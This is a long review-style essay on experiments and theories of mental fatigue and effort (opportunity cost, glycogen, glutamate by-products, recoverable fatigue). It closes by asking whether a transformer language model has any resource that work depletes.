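A defender can say that people who tire of familiar work are really bored, which would make part of the difference a matter of labels. But people's ratings don't cleanly separate fatigue from boredom. Agrawal and colleagues report a 2019 experiment by Marina Milyavskaya and others in which a boring task raised people's ratings of fatigue more than an effortful one did. They suggest that this happened because the scale ran from "fatigued" to "energized", which may not be opposites, or because bored people let their minds wander and this tired them. The second explanation is hard to reconcile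 with their own theory, because they speculate elsewhere in the paper that a wandering mind is replaying experience, and in their theory replay should relieve fatigue.

The last simulation by Agrawal and colleagues partly addresses this problem. The agent moves through a T-shaped maze with a reward of 1 at one end and 5 at the other, and the rewards may swap places every five trips. If the agent becomes unsure about the end it hasn't visited lately, it keeps replaying in cycles however long it has trained, because there is always something new to plan for. Agrawal and colleagues can't say whether this state corresponds to fatigue or boredom. The result could apply to a nurse whose ward changes by the hour, but it doesn't explain why a proofreader, whose spelling rules don't change, is also tired by noon.

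## Experiments that test the opportunity-cost account

Nobody has tested the replay theory directly, but psychologists have run many experiments on the simpler claim it rests on, that people put effort into a task according to what the task and its alternatives are worth. If this is true, a larger reward should restore a tired person's effort, and people should take less care when their time is valuable. People should also find the same task harder, and do it worse, when they have something better to do. The evidence is strongest for the prediction about reward, which nearly every theory shares, and weakest for the one about better alternatives, which distinguishes this account from the others.

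### Paying people to keep going

*Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* (Esterman, Grosso and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment by Hopstaken and others in which people did one task for two hours. Their performance fell, and their pupils widened less in response to each stimulus, a sign of lower arousal. Both recovered when the experimenters then offered a reward. But the reward came only at the end, so the result is open to Gergelyfi's objection that money might have helped fresh people just as much.

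Esterman's group had avoided that problem in earlier work by rewarding people throughout. Reward raised their accuracy from the start but did not slow its decline, even when doing well meant finishing sooner. This seemed to support a resource theory. But Esterman and colleagues suspected that the result came from the way they had paid people, because someone who loses a little money for each mistake has less and less at stake.

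To test this, they showed people photographs that faded into one another every 0.8 seconds for ten minutes. Nine in ten showed a city, and people had to press a key for each. The rest showed a mountain, and people had to avoid pressing. Everyone started with $18. In one version, each wrong press at a mountain cost 25 cents. In the other, mistakes cost nothing until a mountain with a green outline appeared, and pressing at that one lost the whole $18. The experimenters said the outlined mountain could appear at any time, but it always appeared after ten minutes.

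Four groups of 18 students each did the test twice. The table shows how much their accuracy changed per minute. On the accuracy scale, guessing scores 0, and unrewarded people in one group averaged 2.9.

| First run | Change per minute | Second run | Change per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small losses | −0.08 | One large loss | −0.01 |
| One large loss | −0.11 | Small losses | −0.07 |
| No reward | −0.11 | One large loss | 0.00 |
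| One large loss | −0.03 | One large loss | +0.02 |

Nobody who faced the large loss on a second run showed a reliable decline. Practice alone can't explain this, because people who faced small losses on their second run still got worse. The first runs are harder to interpret because the large loss prevented the decline in one group but not in another. The groups were small, so this difference could be chance. Esterman and colleagues think that an unfamiliar task may make extra demands that motivation can't fully offset.

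They conclude that a purely resource-based theory can't be right, because people kept up their performance when the reward at stake stayed constant. But whether it stayed constant depends on how people think about it. In the small-loss version, the next mountain puts 25 cents at risk throughout the run, though the total left to lose shrinks. In the other version, suppose a student expects to see 72 mountains and thinks each is equally likely to be the marked one. The first has a 1 in 72 chance of costing her $18, an average loss of 25 cents. After 36 unmarked mountains the average is 50 cents, and after 54 it is a dollar. If students reasoned at all like this, the incentive to pay attention grew during the run and may have offset a decline that would otherwise have happened, which is compatible with a resource theory.

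Task demands, as well as reward, can restore effort. *Feeling the force* describes a driving simulation by Matthews and Desmond in which tired drivers put in less effort and drove worse on straight stretches of road, but not on bends. If they had no effort left to give, their driving should have worsened most on the bends. They evidently had effort to spare and used it where the road required it, but they would do the same if they were conserving a limited resource.

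### When time is expensive

The average reward rate is what a person usually earns per second, and it can serve as an estimate of the value of their time. If people use that estimate, they should hurry when they have been earning a lot, even in the first few minutes of a session. Otto and Daw tested this in *The opportunity cost of time modulates cognitive effort* (2019), using three online experiments with 32, 50 and 33 people.

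Each trial began with an offer of between 1 and 100 cents for a correct answer, and the offers drifted up and down at random. The final bonus was a few dollars at most. People had 15 or 20 minutes to complete as many trials as they could, so a slow answer used up time that could have gone to the next trial. During periods of high offers, that time was worth more.

In one of Otto and Daw's three experiments, people had 0.6 seconds to judge which of two squares contained more dots. When the average reward rate was one standard deviation higher, they answered about 1% faster but less accurately. The coefficients imply that accuracy on a typical trial fell from about 65% to 61%. In the other two experiments, people also answered faster and less accurately when they had been earning more, though the text and tables give different sizes for these effects.

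To test whether people were concentrating less or only hurrying, Otto and Daw fitted a standard model of quick decisions to the dots data. In this model, a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold, then answers. Hurrying means setting a lower threshold. When the average reward rate was high, people set a lower threshold but also gathered evidence less efficiently, which suggests that they were paying less attention.

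In the third experiment, a coloured, patterned box appeared on the screen, and its position determined whether people had to report its colour or its pattern. This was a stricter test because slower answers were no more accurate than fast ones, so people had no reason to trade accuracy for speed. They still made more mistakes when they had been earning a lot. Otto and Daw suggest that a high reward rate automatically makes people withdraw effort. This may be a useful habit in general, but here it cost people money, so it is hard to describe as a sensible weighing of costs and benefits.

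Another result fits the account less well. At a given average reward rate, people should take more care on a trial worth 90 cents than on one worth 10 cents. But the reward on offer had no detectable effect on speed or accuracy in any of the experiments. People seem to have responded to their recent earnings but ignored the current reward. Otto and Daw call this puzzling and suggest that the two influences may have partly cancelled out, or that seeing a number matters less than receiving the money.

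A resource theorist could also reply that high recent earnings were partly a sign of recent effort, because people earned money only for correct answers. In the running average that best fitted the data, a reward's weight halved in about four minutes, which is long enough for effort to have had some effect. But this is only a partial reply, because the random drift in the offers probably caused much of the variation in earnings. The experiments also did not measure tiredness, and the only alternative to each trial was another trial of the same task. They show that the opportunity cost of time affects how carefully people think, but not that it makes them tired.

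Toro-Serey, Kane and McGuire (2021), in *Choices favoring cognitive effort in a foraging environment decrease when multiple forms*, tested whether mental effort deters people beyond the time a task takes. They offered 84 people a series of rewards of 4, 8 or 20 cents. To earn a reward, one group switched between short attention tasks, a second squeezed a handgrip hard, a third squeezed it gently, and a fourth waited. Turning down an offer let people move on to the next one sooner.

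The best policy depended on what else was available. When each task took 10 seconds and the gap between offers was 6 seconds, a person who accepted only the 8-cent and 20-cent offers earned about 0.7 cents a second, ignoring the brief screens before and after each task. Ten seconds were therefore worth about 7 cents, so the best policy was to reject the 4-cent offers and accept the larger ones. People came fairly close to this policy, which suggests that they keep track of what their time is worth.

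In Toro-Serey and colleagues' first experiment, the group doing attention tasks accepted more offers than was best, while the groups that waited or squeezed hard accepted too few. This fits poorly with Kurzban and colleagues' account, in which the attention tasks should have had a higher opportunity cost than waiting because they leave no room for daydreaming. In a second experiment, each person met several kinds of demand, and the preference for mental work disappeared with experience. Toro-Serey and colleagues had predicted that people would favour waiting once they could compare the demands, but they did not. They suggest that mental work makes time seem to pass faster, which would lower the perceived opportunity cost of a long trial.

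### Changing what else there is to do

Almost any theory of choice would predict that people choose a task less often when the alternative improves. As *Too hard, too easy, or just right?* points out, opportunity-cost models also predict that the alternative will affect how a task feels while people are doing it and how well they do it.

Embrey, Mason and colleagues (2025), in *On-task errors drive effort avoidance more than opportunity costs*, tested the opportunity-cost account in three experiments that kept the task the same and varied the alternative. They first varied the alternative's value. People did n-back and a task called Add-N, each worth either 5 or 50 points, and the researchers compared groups for whom the two tasks had equal or unequal values. The value of the alternative had no effect on how effortful or boring people found the task, or on their speed and accuracy.

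Money may be a weak temptation in a laboratory, so in the other two experiments Embrey and colleagues varied how enjoyable the alternative was. While doing n-back, some people had a video game as the alternative (Mario in one experiment, Pong in the other), and others had only a word-counting task. This time people's ratings of effort and boredom may have changed with the alternative, but their accuracy and response times did not. According to the paper's *Supplementary Materials* (2024), accuracy in the Mario experiment was about the same in both groups and tended to improve over the session.

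These results count against the claim that the feeling of effort makes people withdraw control from a task. If the game made n-back feel harder, that feeling should have made people try less, but they performed no worse. The results fit Kool and Botvinick's view somewhat better, since on that view the alternative doesn't affect how effortful the work is. But a change in ratings, if real, would be a problem for their view too.

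Embrey and colleagues suggest that people avoid hard tasks because they dislike making mistakes. In the Pong experiment, people could leave n-back whenever they liked, and they were more likely to leave the more errors they had made in the current block. Taken at face value, the estimate implies that going from 10% errors to 30% roughly doubles the odds of leaving. Offering Pong rather than word counting as the alternative had no reliable effect on leaving, but the estimate is so imprecise that Pong could have halved the odds or multiplied them by five.

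The errors could also be an effect of giving up rather than its cause. The researchers did not control how many errors people made, and someone whose mind is already on the game will make more errors and be more likely to leave. Earlier evidence also suggests that errors are not the whole explanation. In six experiments by Kool et al. (2010), people tended to choose the less demanding of two courses of action, and avoiding errors did not fully account for this preference.

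Embrey and colleagues asked about effort and boredom, while Dora, van Hooff and colleagues (2022) asked about fatigue in *The effect of opportunity costs on mental fatigue in labor/leisure trade-offs*. In four preregistered experiments with 430 people, participants repeatedly rated how tired they were and chose between a paid work task and an unpaid leisure task. The more tired they became, the more often they chose leisure. Massar and colleagues had mentioned one earlier study of such a link, which found no significant correlation.

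Dora and colleagues then varied the value of the leisure task in two of the experiments and the value of the work in another. Neither people's tiredness nor their choices changed. This is weaker evidence against the opportunity-cost account than it first appears, because the experiments may have changed the opportunity cost very little. If people did not choose the improved leisure task more often, they may not have found it much more attractive.

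In unplanned analyses, Dora and colleagues found that people who valued the leisure task more became more tired while working and less tired during leisure. They describe the results as "cautious support" for the opportunity-cost account. Caution is needed because people who tire easily may value leisure more for that reason, in which case the leisure task's value doesn't explain their tiredness.

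Together, the two sets of experiments give little support to the account's most distinctive prediction. They don't refute it, because an alternative in an online or laboratory session may never be as tempting as a message about a flat. But if the pull of alternatives explains everyday fatigue, deliberately increasing that pull in an experiment should have some measurable effect.

### Why reward does not decide between the theories

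Suppose again that the four quarters of a proofreader's attention are worth 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 units a minute on the text, and that she gives up 1.25 units for each quarter she uses. She should give the text two quarters. If her pay doubles, the quarters are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1, and she should give it three. On the opportunity-cost account, the 1.25 units are what a quarter of her attention would bring her if she daydreamed. If she is saving a stock, they are what the amount a quarter uses up would be worth to her this evening. In both cases, doubling her pay increases her effort by the same amount.

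If reward fails to restore effort, that doesn't distinguish the two theories either. The cost of her effort may have risen to 5 units because her resource is low or because a much better alternative has appeared, and doubling her pay would be too little in either case. Otto et al. (2026) note that the economic view of mental effort is "largely tacit about the source of these costs". It describes how people respond to the cost of effort, and they respond in much the same way whatever its source.

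The theories differ on what makes a person reluctant to exert effort. In resource-depletion theories, reluctance depends on how much of the resource past effort has used and how much the person expects to need later. In the 2013 version of the opportunity-cost theory, it depends only on what else the person could be doing now. An experimenter can therefore vary past effort or expected future need while holding the available alternatives fixed, or do the reverse.

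| Change | If effort drains a stock | If effort has an opportunity cost (2013 version) |
|---|---|---|
| More pay, same past work and alternatives | More effort | More effort |
| Better alternative, same past work | No change | Task feels harder and goes worse |
| More past work, same alternatives | Task feels harder and goes worse | No change |

Embrey's and Dora's groups varied the alternative to the task. The clearest evidence on the effect of past work is the 2025 ego depletion study, in which half an hour or more of demanding work made people do worse on a later test. *Feeling the force* compared 16 people after a day in a helicopter simulator and after a free day. When they were tired, they felt less difference in effort between easy and hard versions of the n-back task. The researchers had expected this because tired people have to make an effort even when the task is easy.

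Present evidence suggests that past work matters more than the alternatives an experimenter can offer, and the 2013 version of the account predicts poorly in both comparisons. These results don't yet show that work depletes a stock, because two other theories also predict that past work will matter without anything being used up. Inzlicht, Schmeichel and Macrae propose that work makes the alternatives more attractive, and Agrawal and colleagues propose that it makes rest more useful.

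A better experiment would vary both how demanding people's earlier work was and how appealing the alternative to a final task is. It would give some people two hours of demanding work and others two hours of easy work, at the same pay, and then offer half of each group a pleasant alternative to the final task and the other half a dull one. If Inzlicht, Schmeichel and Macrae are right, the pleasant alternative should harm the tired group's performance more than the other group's. If demanding work only depletes a resource, the tired group should do worse by the same amount whichever alternative they have.

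The pleasant alternative should be something that needs hardly any executive control, such as listening to music. If it were a game such as Pong, people might hold back on the final task to save effort for it, and a resource theory would predict the same drop as an opportunity-cost theory. The experimenters would also have to check from people's choices that the alternative was more attractive, which was a problem in Dora's experiments. They would need to measure performance and ask separately about tiredness and effort, since the alternative in Embrey's experiments may have affected ratings without affecting scores.

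## Accounts that join a bodily cost to a valuation

Suppose such an experiment found that two hours of hard work made people do worse on the final task, and that offering a pleasant alternative worsened the tired people's performance most. Both theories could still be true, because the resource-depletion account describes what work does to the brain or body, while the opportunity-cost account describes how the mind decides what to do. Work could change the brain, and the mind could take that change into account when it decides.

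The clerk who saves her last sheets of paper for Friday's client has a limited stock, and the opportunity cost of using a sheet now depends on what it would earn later. That cost rises as the stack shrinks, even if nobody makes her a better offer. An account that values a bodily resource in this way can explain why work feels harder at noon than at nine.

An account that joins the two ideas needs three parts. Work must change some state of the brain or body, and rest must at least partly reverse the change. The brain must detect that state, at least roughly. What it detects must then affect a choice, such as whether to continue or how hard to try. The replay theory has the same structure, but the state is a backlog of unprocessed experience. The theories below propose a chemical state in the brain or leave the nature of the state open.

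### Planning an energy budget

Christie and Schrater use optimal control theory, the mathematics of steering a system over time, such as a rocket with limited fuel. The state in their model is the energy available in a small region of the brain. Some of it is in neurons and some in astrocytes, which support neurons and store energy as glycogen, a compact form of glucose. The control is the strength of a chemical signal that recruits more neurons to a task. Recruiting more neurons improves performance but uses energy faster.

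The energy moves like water between two buckets joined by a pipe. The blood fills both, and a pump draws water out of the neurons' bucket, which holds a tenth as much as the astrocytes'. The pump's rate is

energy used = γ × u × (1 − e^(−δ × H)),

where u is the strength of the signal, H is the energy level in the neurons on a scale from 0 to 100, and γ sets the scale. Christie and Schrater set δ to 0.05. The term in brackets is then 0.99 when the neurons are full, 0.63 when H is 20 and 0.39 when H is 10. Neurons with a tenth of their energy left therefore deliver only about 40% of the activity that the same signal would get from full ones. A stronger signal can make up some of the difference, much like the compensatory effort in Hockey's theory.

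The model maximizes total reward over a period, minus a penalty of λ × u at each step. The penalty represents the intrinsic dislike of control that Kool and Botvinick propose. If λ is zero, effort is not unpleasant in itself, and any reluctance must come from planning.

Planning how to use limited energy can look like reluctance. Suppose a student has 12 units of energy for three hours of revision and can't refill them. Her learning in each hour equals the square root of the units she spends, so doubling her effort less than doubles her learning.

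| Plan | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Total learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start flat out | 9 units | 3 units | 0 units | 4.7 |
| Spread evenly | 4 units | 4 units | 4 units | 6.0 |

The even plan of 4 units an hour is best, although someone watching her in the first hour might think she disliked hard work. If the first hour's learning counted double, her best plan would be to use 8 units in that hour and 2 in each of the others, so a greater reward would lead her to use effort she was holding back. Under the even plan, using an extra unit now would reduce her later learning by about 0.25. If she had only 6 units in total, it would reduce it by about 0.35. An extra unit of effort therefore takes away more later learning when she has fewer units, even though what she plans to do in the three hours is the same.

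In Christie and Schrater's simulations, an agent that considered only the current step used a strong signal from the start and quickly drained its glycogen. An agent that planned 100 steps ahead held back at first and earned more reward overall. In another simulation, the agent could earn rewards only in certain periods. It did worse in the second period than in the first because the break between them only partly restored its glycogen.

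They offer this as an explanation of ego depletion. But their model covers roughly 20 minutes to several hours, the time they think glycogen takes to run down, so it gives little reason to expect an effect from a few minutes of resisting chocolate. It fits the later replications, which found almost nothing after short tasks and a clear effect after half an hour or more, better than it fits the experiments it was meant to explain.

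### Glycogen as the stock

Glycogen avoids some of the problems with blood glucose. A store inside the brain could run down while the level in the blood hardly changed. The store can also matter despite being small, because it supports neurons when they are busiest, even though it supplies only an estimated 1% to 6% of the brain's energy in normal conditions.

The most detailed evidence that Christie and Schrater cite comes from mouse optic nerves. Experimenters stimulated the nerves in a solution without glucose, and they kept signalling for up to 20 minutes while their glycogen fell steadily. Nerves that started with more glycogen signalled for longer. Stimulation also lowered glycogen when glucose was present, though more slowly. In rats whose brain glucose had fallen almost to zero, glycogen sustained brain activity for two hours.

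Neural activity drains glycogen, but these findings don't establish that an afternoon of paperwork drains it enough to matter. The most dramatic results come from brains or nerves without their normal supply of glucose. Christie and Schrater chose their model's constants to match the optic nerve data, so the model's resemblance to those data is not evidence about people.

One such account proposes that the feeling of fatigue warns that a bodily store will run out if work continues at the present rate. If so, a large reward can still get a tired person to work, as in the later version of the strength model, but only until the store runs out.

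Christie and Schrater suggest keeping a person's blood sugar high, so that the brain needs to draw little on glycogen. If people avoid mental effort only to save glycogen, they should then stop avoiding it. If they still avoid it, Christie and Schrater would conclude that effort has an intrinsic cost. That would not follow, because people might be avoiding effort in order to daydream instead, and extra sugar would not remove that reason.

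### Whether the rival theories are special cases

Christie and Schrater claim that their framework contains both the resource-depletion and opportunity-cost theories. In their view, an opportunity cost arises when an agent has more than one task to choose from, and a limited-resource theory describes how the resource changes without specifying what the agent is trying to achieve.

The second half of the claim is roughly right about the original strength model, but Baumeister and colleagues had already proposed in 2007 that people save self-control for later, which is a goal, though a vague one. Christie and Schrater add a rule for how much to save.

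The first half is less convincing. If energy in Christie and Schrater's model is unlimited and λ is zero, the agent works at full strength on whichever task is most rewarding, and nothing in the model makes this unpleasant. Kurzban and colleagues say that the same agent should feel effort in proportion to the value of its second-best task. To include Kurzban's theory, Christie and Schrater would have to add a limit on control that several tasks share and a feeling that tracks the value of the second-best task. Optimal control theory can accommodate both, but it can accommodate almost any account of choice over time, so this is little support for their particular model.

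Their criticism that cost-benefit theories assume "a limited bandwidth but unlimited resources" is fair to the 2013 theory insofar as nothing in that theory changes as work goes on. But Kurzban and colleagues don't need energy to be unlimited, only for some other limit to take effect first. The criticism also doesn't apply to every opportunity-cost theory. In the replay theory, the value of stopping changes with experience, even though no resource is used up.

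### By-products of a day's hard work

Work could also change the brain by producing substances that build up. In *A neuro-metabolic account of why daylong cognitive work alters the control of economic decisions*, Wiehler, Branzoli and colleagues (2022) propose that executive control produces potentially harmful by-products and becomes more costly as the brain has to clear them. A by-product can limit work just as a stock does, because its build-up leaves less room for more, and clearing it restores that room.

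They argue that a purely functional theory can't be the whole explanation. If there were a good reason to change tasks, the brain could simply change, without a feeling of fatigue. This argument is weak, because the feeling may be how the brain brings the change about. Their better argument is that people with burnout or depression are often too tired to enjoy the opportunities that fatigue is supposed to direct them towards. Even so, a useful signal can malfunction, as pain does when it outlasts an injury.

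In their experiment, 40 people worked for six and a quarter hours on the same tasks as Blain's volunteers, 24 on the hard versions and 16 on the easy ones. After each block of 24 letters, everyone made four choices between a smaller reward with little or no drawback and €50 with a greater one. The drawback was a wait, half an hour more of the switching task, half an hour on an exercise bike or the risk of getting nothing. The experimenters set the smaller rewards so that each person began the day choosing them about half the time.

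Both groups kept their accuracy above 80%, and their ratings of tiredness rose by similar amounts. But only the group with the hard tasks moved towards options that needed less waiting or effort. Neither group became more averse to risk. Wiehler and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that control had become costlier, since waiting and working both require it and accepting a gamble doesn't. The 2013 opportunity-cost theory does little to explain the difference between the groups, because both had the same options. The hard-task group's pupils also widened less during choices as the day went on, a sign that people were putting less effort into deciding.

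The researchers used magnetic resonance spectroscopy, which measures the concentration of certain substances in living tissue. They scanned the left lateral prefrontal cortex, an area that executive control relies on, and the primary visual cortex at the start, middle and end of the day. By the end, the hard group had more glutamate in the prefrontal area than the easy group, but the two groups did not differ in the visual area. Glutamate is the main chemical that neurons use to excite one another, and too much of it outside the cells can damage them.

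Unexpectedly, the groups differed because glutamate fell in the easy group; it did not clearly rise in the hard group. Wiehler and colleagues can explain this with a model in which control adds glutamate and the brain clears a fixed share of what is there. If both groups start at 50 units and clear 20% an hour, hard work that adds 10 units an hour keeps the level at 50, while easy work that adds 4 lets it fall to 44, then 39, then 35. The model fits only if glutamate was already high in the morning, which the researchers attribute to the unfamiliar scanner and instructions.

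That explanation creates another problem, because if glutamate concentration sets the cost of control, the hard group should have been as reluctant in the morning as in the evening. Wiehler and colleagues therefore need their second measure, of how freely glutamate and the related substance glutamine diffuse through the tissue. Diffusion increased in the hard group's prefrontal cortex. They interpret this as a build-up outside the cells, where molecules move faster. People whose diffusion increased more also shifted further towards the low-cost options (a correlation of 0.43), but the corresponding correlation for glutamate concentration was not statistically significant.

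Möller (2022), in *Considerations on gradual glutamate accumulation related to cognitive task performance*, shows that the measured amounts are incompatible with this interpretation. The groups differed by about 10%, or roughly 1 millimole of glutamate per litre of brain tissue. The space outside the cells makes up about a fifth of the cortex, so if all the extra glutamate were there, its concentration would be about 5 millimoles per litre, around a hundred times the level that kills neurons within minutes. He also estimates that even if every synapse released its glutamate at once, the measured total would rise by only 0.15%, which the scanner could not detect.

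Möller's objection does not affect the finding that choices shifted, and the groups' brains may still have differed chemically. But the difference was probably inside the cells and may reflect how fast they were burning fuel. He also points out that the researchers took no measurement before the tasks began, so the easy group's decline may mean only that their task had become routine. He considers it still plausible that control exhausts some resource, so the scans are compatible with a shortage of fuel as well as a build-up of waste.

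Wiehler and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and allow that the critical substance may be something linked to glutamate rather than glutamate itself. They cannot explain why cognitive control should produce more of it than vision does. Mathias Pessiglione, the study's senior researcher, still favours the by-product explanation. RISC's *Origins and consequences of cognitive fatigue* (2025), the announcement of his February 2026 seminar, describes the by-products as potentially toxic but says that there is no mature theory of cognitive fatigue.

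Later chemical evidence is hard to reconcile with a simple build-up. *Neurometabolic predictors of mental effort in the frontal cortex* used a more powerful scanner and found that people with more lactate and aspartate in a medial frontal area were more averse to mental effort. People with intermediate levels of glutamate exerted the most effort. These are differences between people, so they don't show how a day's work affects any one person, but they are a reason not to assume that more glutamate always makes people more averse to effort.

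### Fatigue that a short rest removes, and fatigue that it doesn't

An account can also estimate the state from behaviour without identifying it. Müller, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2021) did this with physical effort in *Neural and computational mechanisms of momentary fatigue and persistence in effort-based choice*. In a brain scanner, 36 people made 216 choices between resting for five seconds for 1 credit and squeezing a handgrip for 6, 8 or 10 credits. The squeeze required 30%, 39% or 48% of their maximum force.

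Before the main task, the same people made similar choices knowing they would have to carry out only a random tenth of them. They accepted at least 95% of the offers that later appeared in it. Once they had to act on every choice, they increasingly turned down the harder and worse-paid offers, even though they could nearly always manage the force.

In Müller and colleagues' model, fatigue makes each unit of effort count for more. It has two parts. Recoverable fatigue rises with each squeeze and falls with each rest, while unrecoverable fatigue rises with each squeeze and never falls during the session. In a simplified form, the value of an offer is

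value = reward − k × F × effort²,

where k is a person's usual dislike of effort and F rises with the sum of the two kinds of fatigue.

Suppose that k is 0.5, F starts at 1, and an offer pays 6 credits for an effort of 3. The offer is worth 6 − 4.5 = 1.5 credits, so the person takes it instead of the 1 credit for resting. After several squeezes, each kind of fatigue has added 0.1 to F. The offer is now worth 0.6, so she rests. Resting removes the recoverable part and raises the offer's value to 1.05, so she goes back to work. Once unrecoverable fatigue alone has added 0.2, resting can no longer make this offer worthwhile, but she would still accept 10 credits for the same effort, since that is worth 4.6.

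The model with both parts predicted people's choices better than versions with one part or neither. In a separate experiment, 40 people squeezed or rested as instructed and rated their tiredness after each trial. The two-part model also fitted these ratings best. Tiredness rose with effort and fell after rest, but the size of the reward did not affect it. This matches the finding in the Sudoku experiments that reward restores effort without removing tiredness.

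"Unrecoverable" means only that rests of a few seconds didn't help. A night's sleep presumably would, and an hour's break might. Müller and colleagues can't fully rule out that this slow component is boredom or simply time spent on the task. They also leave open whether either kind of fatigue is psychological or metabolic, and whether the model applies to mental effort. The division still matters for the other theories, because a change over hours in glycogen or a by-product might explain the slow component but can hardly explain why a five-second pause makes someone willing to squeeze again.

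### What could read the state

None of these accounts identifies a sensor for the bodily cost. Christie and Schrater infer that some circuit must track glycogen and pass the information to the areas that control effort, but they don't say which circuit. Wiehler and colleagues suggest that the anterior cingulate cortex adjusts the intensity of control, but say it is unclear how the brain would monitor glutamate. Müller's group found that activity in parts of the cingulate and lateral frontal cortex tracked the two kinds of fatigue, while activity in the ventral striatum tracked the value of an offer after discounting for fatigue. A combined theory needs both functions, but a region whose activity varies with estimated fatigue isn't necessarily measuring it.

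There is better evidence that the state of the lateral prefrontal cortex affects choices. In seminar slides, Pessiglione (2024) reports from the earlier day-long experiment that hard work lowered activity in this area and in no other, and that the drop statistically accounted for the shift towards immediate rewards. In *Causal role of lateral prefrontal cortex in mental effort and fatigue*, Soutschek and Tobler (2020) disrupted the area with magnetic stimulation. People then became less willing to do a demanding memory task for a reward, as expected if the area supplies the control the task needs. But their fatigue from accumulated effort also decreased, so the same area may help produce the signal that makes tired people stop.

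Holroyd (2024), in *The controllosphere*, argues that the brain's wiring makes some patterns of activity more energy-efficient than others, and that mental effort results from being in the inefficient ones. He contrasts this with theories in which effort prompts a switch to something more rewarding. Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau (2026), in *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?*, use the same idea to explain why three-back takes more effort than one-back. They say three-back requires the brain to hold less stable patterns, which takes more energy, as standing on a slope takes more than standing on flat ground.

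This account explains why a task is hard, but not why the same task is harder at noon than at nine o'clock unless something about the brain has changed in between, so a theory of fatigue would have to add one of the states described above. It also has trouble explaining why absorbing work feels effortless although it needs a great deal of control. Otto and colleagues suggest that people feel the gap between the energy they use and the progress they notice. This would not require a sensor for any particular chemical, but the brain would have to track its own energy use with some accuracy.

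How people feel and what they choose may depend on different signals. In Christie and Schrater's model, the feeling of fatigue guides conservation, so feelings and choices should change together. They did in Müller's handgrip experiments, where one model fitted both choices and ratings. But Wiehler's two groups reported equal tiredness and chose differently, perhaps because each person rated tiredness on their own scale. *Cognitive task avoidance correlates with fatigue-induced performance decrement* found that tiring people did not systematically make them avoid a working memory task. Those whose performance dropped more tended to avoid it more, but neither the drop nor the avoidance was related to how tired they felt.

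## Whether anything is depleted in a system with fixed computation per token

Resource-depletion theories and theories that combine a bodily cost with a valuation both require that mental work change some state of the brain or body. In a language model, that state would have to be part of the computation. Most large language models are transformers, which are far easier to inspect than brains. Engineers know exactly what a transformer keeps from one step to the next, so they can check whether any of it is depleted.

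### How a transformer writes one token

A transformer reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It chooses each new token in four steps:

1. It turns every token of the text so far into a long list of numbers.
2. It passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism that engineers call attention brings information from earlier tokens into a token's list, and another block then transforms each list on its own.
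3. After the last layer, it turns the newest token's list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.
4. It picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and starts again.

In each layer, the program multiplies the lists by large tables of numbers called weights. A large model has billions of weights. Training sets them, and they then stay the same no matter how much the model writes.

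Attention works a little like a search. The weights give the newest token a query and give every token so far a key and a value, all of which are lists of numbers. The program compares the query with each key to get a score s, then turns the scores into attention weights, which are shares that always add up to one:

attention weight of a token = e^(its score) ÷ (the sum of e^(score) over all tokens so far).

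The newest token then receives an average of the values, weighted by attention. Adding a token at the end doesn't change the keys and values of the tokens before it, so the program stores those in a KV cache and computes only the new token's.

### How fixed the computation is

Passing a token through the model's weights requires the same amount of arithmetic whether it is the tenth token or the ten-thousandth. Attention requires more as the text grows, because each new token is compared with more earlier ones. Suppose the model represents each token as a list of 4,000 numbers. In a common design, the weights of one layer then require about 12 × 4,000² = 192 million multiplications per token, and attending to each earlier token requires another 2 × 4,000 = 8,000.

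| Earlier tokens | Multiplications for the weights (millions) | Multiplications for attention (millions) | Total (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 192 | 8 | 200 |
| 24,000 | 192 | 192 | 384 |
| 100,000 | 192 | 800 | 992 |

A token late in a long text can therefore take five times as much arithmetic as one near the beginning. This slightly resembles Wiehler's proposal that executive control becomes more demanding over a day's work. But the program does all the arithmetic that the length requires, so a late token takes longer to produce but gets no less computation. The amount of arithmetic depends only on how long the text is. A model that has read a 100,000-token manual and written nothing needs as much arithmetic for its next token as one that wrote all 100,000 tokens itself.

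Some designs change these figures. If a layer attends only to the last few thousand tokens, its computation per token stops rising once the text exceeds that length. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many alternative blocks, so different tokens use different weights, though usually the same number of them. Other designs skip layers for easy tokens, so the amount of computation varies with the text, but not with how long the model has been running.

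Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they may produce thousands of tokens of this "thinking" for a hard question but only a few dozen for an easy one. The number of thinking tokens is the closest thing a language model has to effort, and it can decrease. In Anthropic's Claude models, it can differ from one request to the next, according to Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows*.

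In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default effort setting of Claude Code, its programming assistant, from high to medium because long thinking sometimes made the program look frozen. Users said it felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change a month later, according to its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The lower setting applied as much to the first request of the day as to the hundredth, so it was not a form of fatigue, although someone who saw only the answers might have thought the model was getting tired.

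### Looking for a stock

Generating a token does not deplete the model's weights, because it only reads them. André and colleagues think that long or intense use weakens connections in the brain, but a transformer in ordinary use has no counterpart to this. The computer needs electricity but draws it continuously from the mains. A chip that overheats may slow down until it cools, which is perhaps the closest equivalent to muscle fatigue, but this delays the next token without changing the probability of each possible token.

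Attention weights are limited because they must add up to one. Suppose one earlier token matters for the next word and has a score of 4, while all the others score 0. Since e⁴ is about 55, the important token gets 55 times as much weight as any other. Among 100 others it gets 35% of the attention, but among 10,000 it gets only about half a per cent, so the model may miss it. This is a limit on capacity, and writing more text doesn't use that capacity up, because each new token has a full 100% of attention to distribute. Deleting all but 100 of the irrelevant tokens would immediately return the important token's share to 35%.

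Longer texts don't have to dilute attention this much. If the model has learned to give the important token a score of 10, that token gets 69% of the attention even among 10,000 others. A transformer also runs many attention mechanisms in parallel, each with its own weights that add up to one.

The best candidate for a depletable resource is room in the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes the window as a hard limit on the model's input and notes that answers often get worse well before the text reaches that limit. Many current Claude models have a million-token window, which must hold both the input and the answer.

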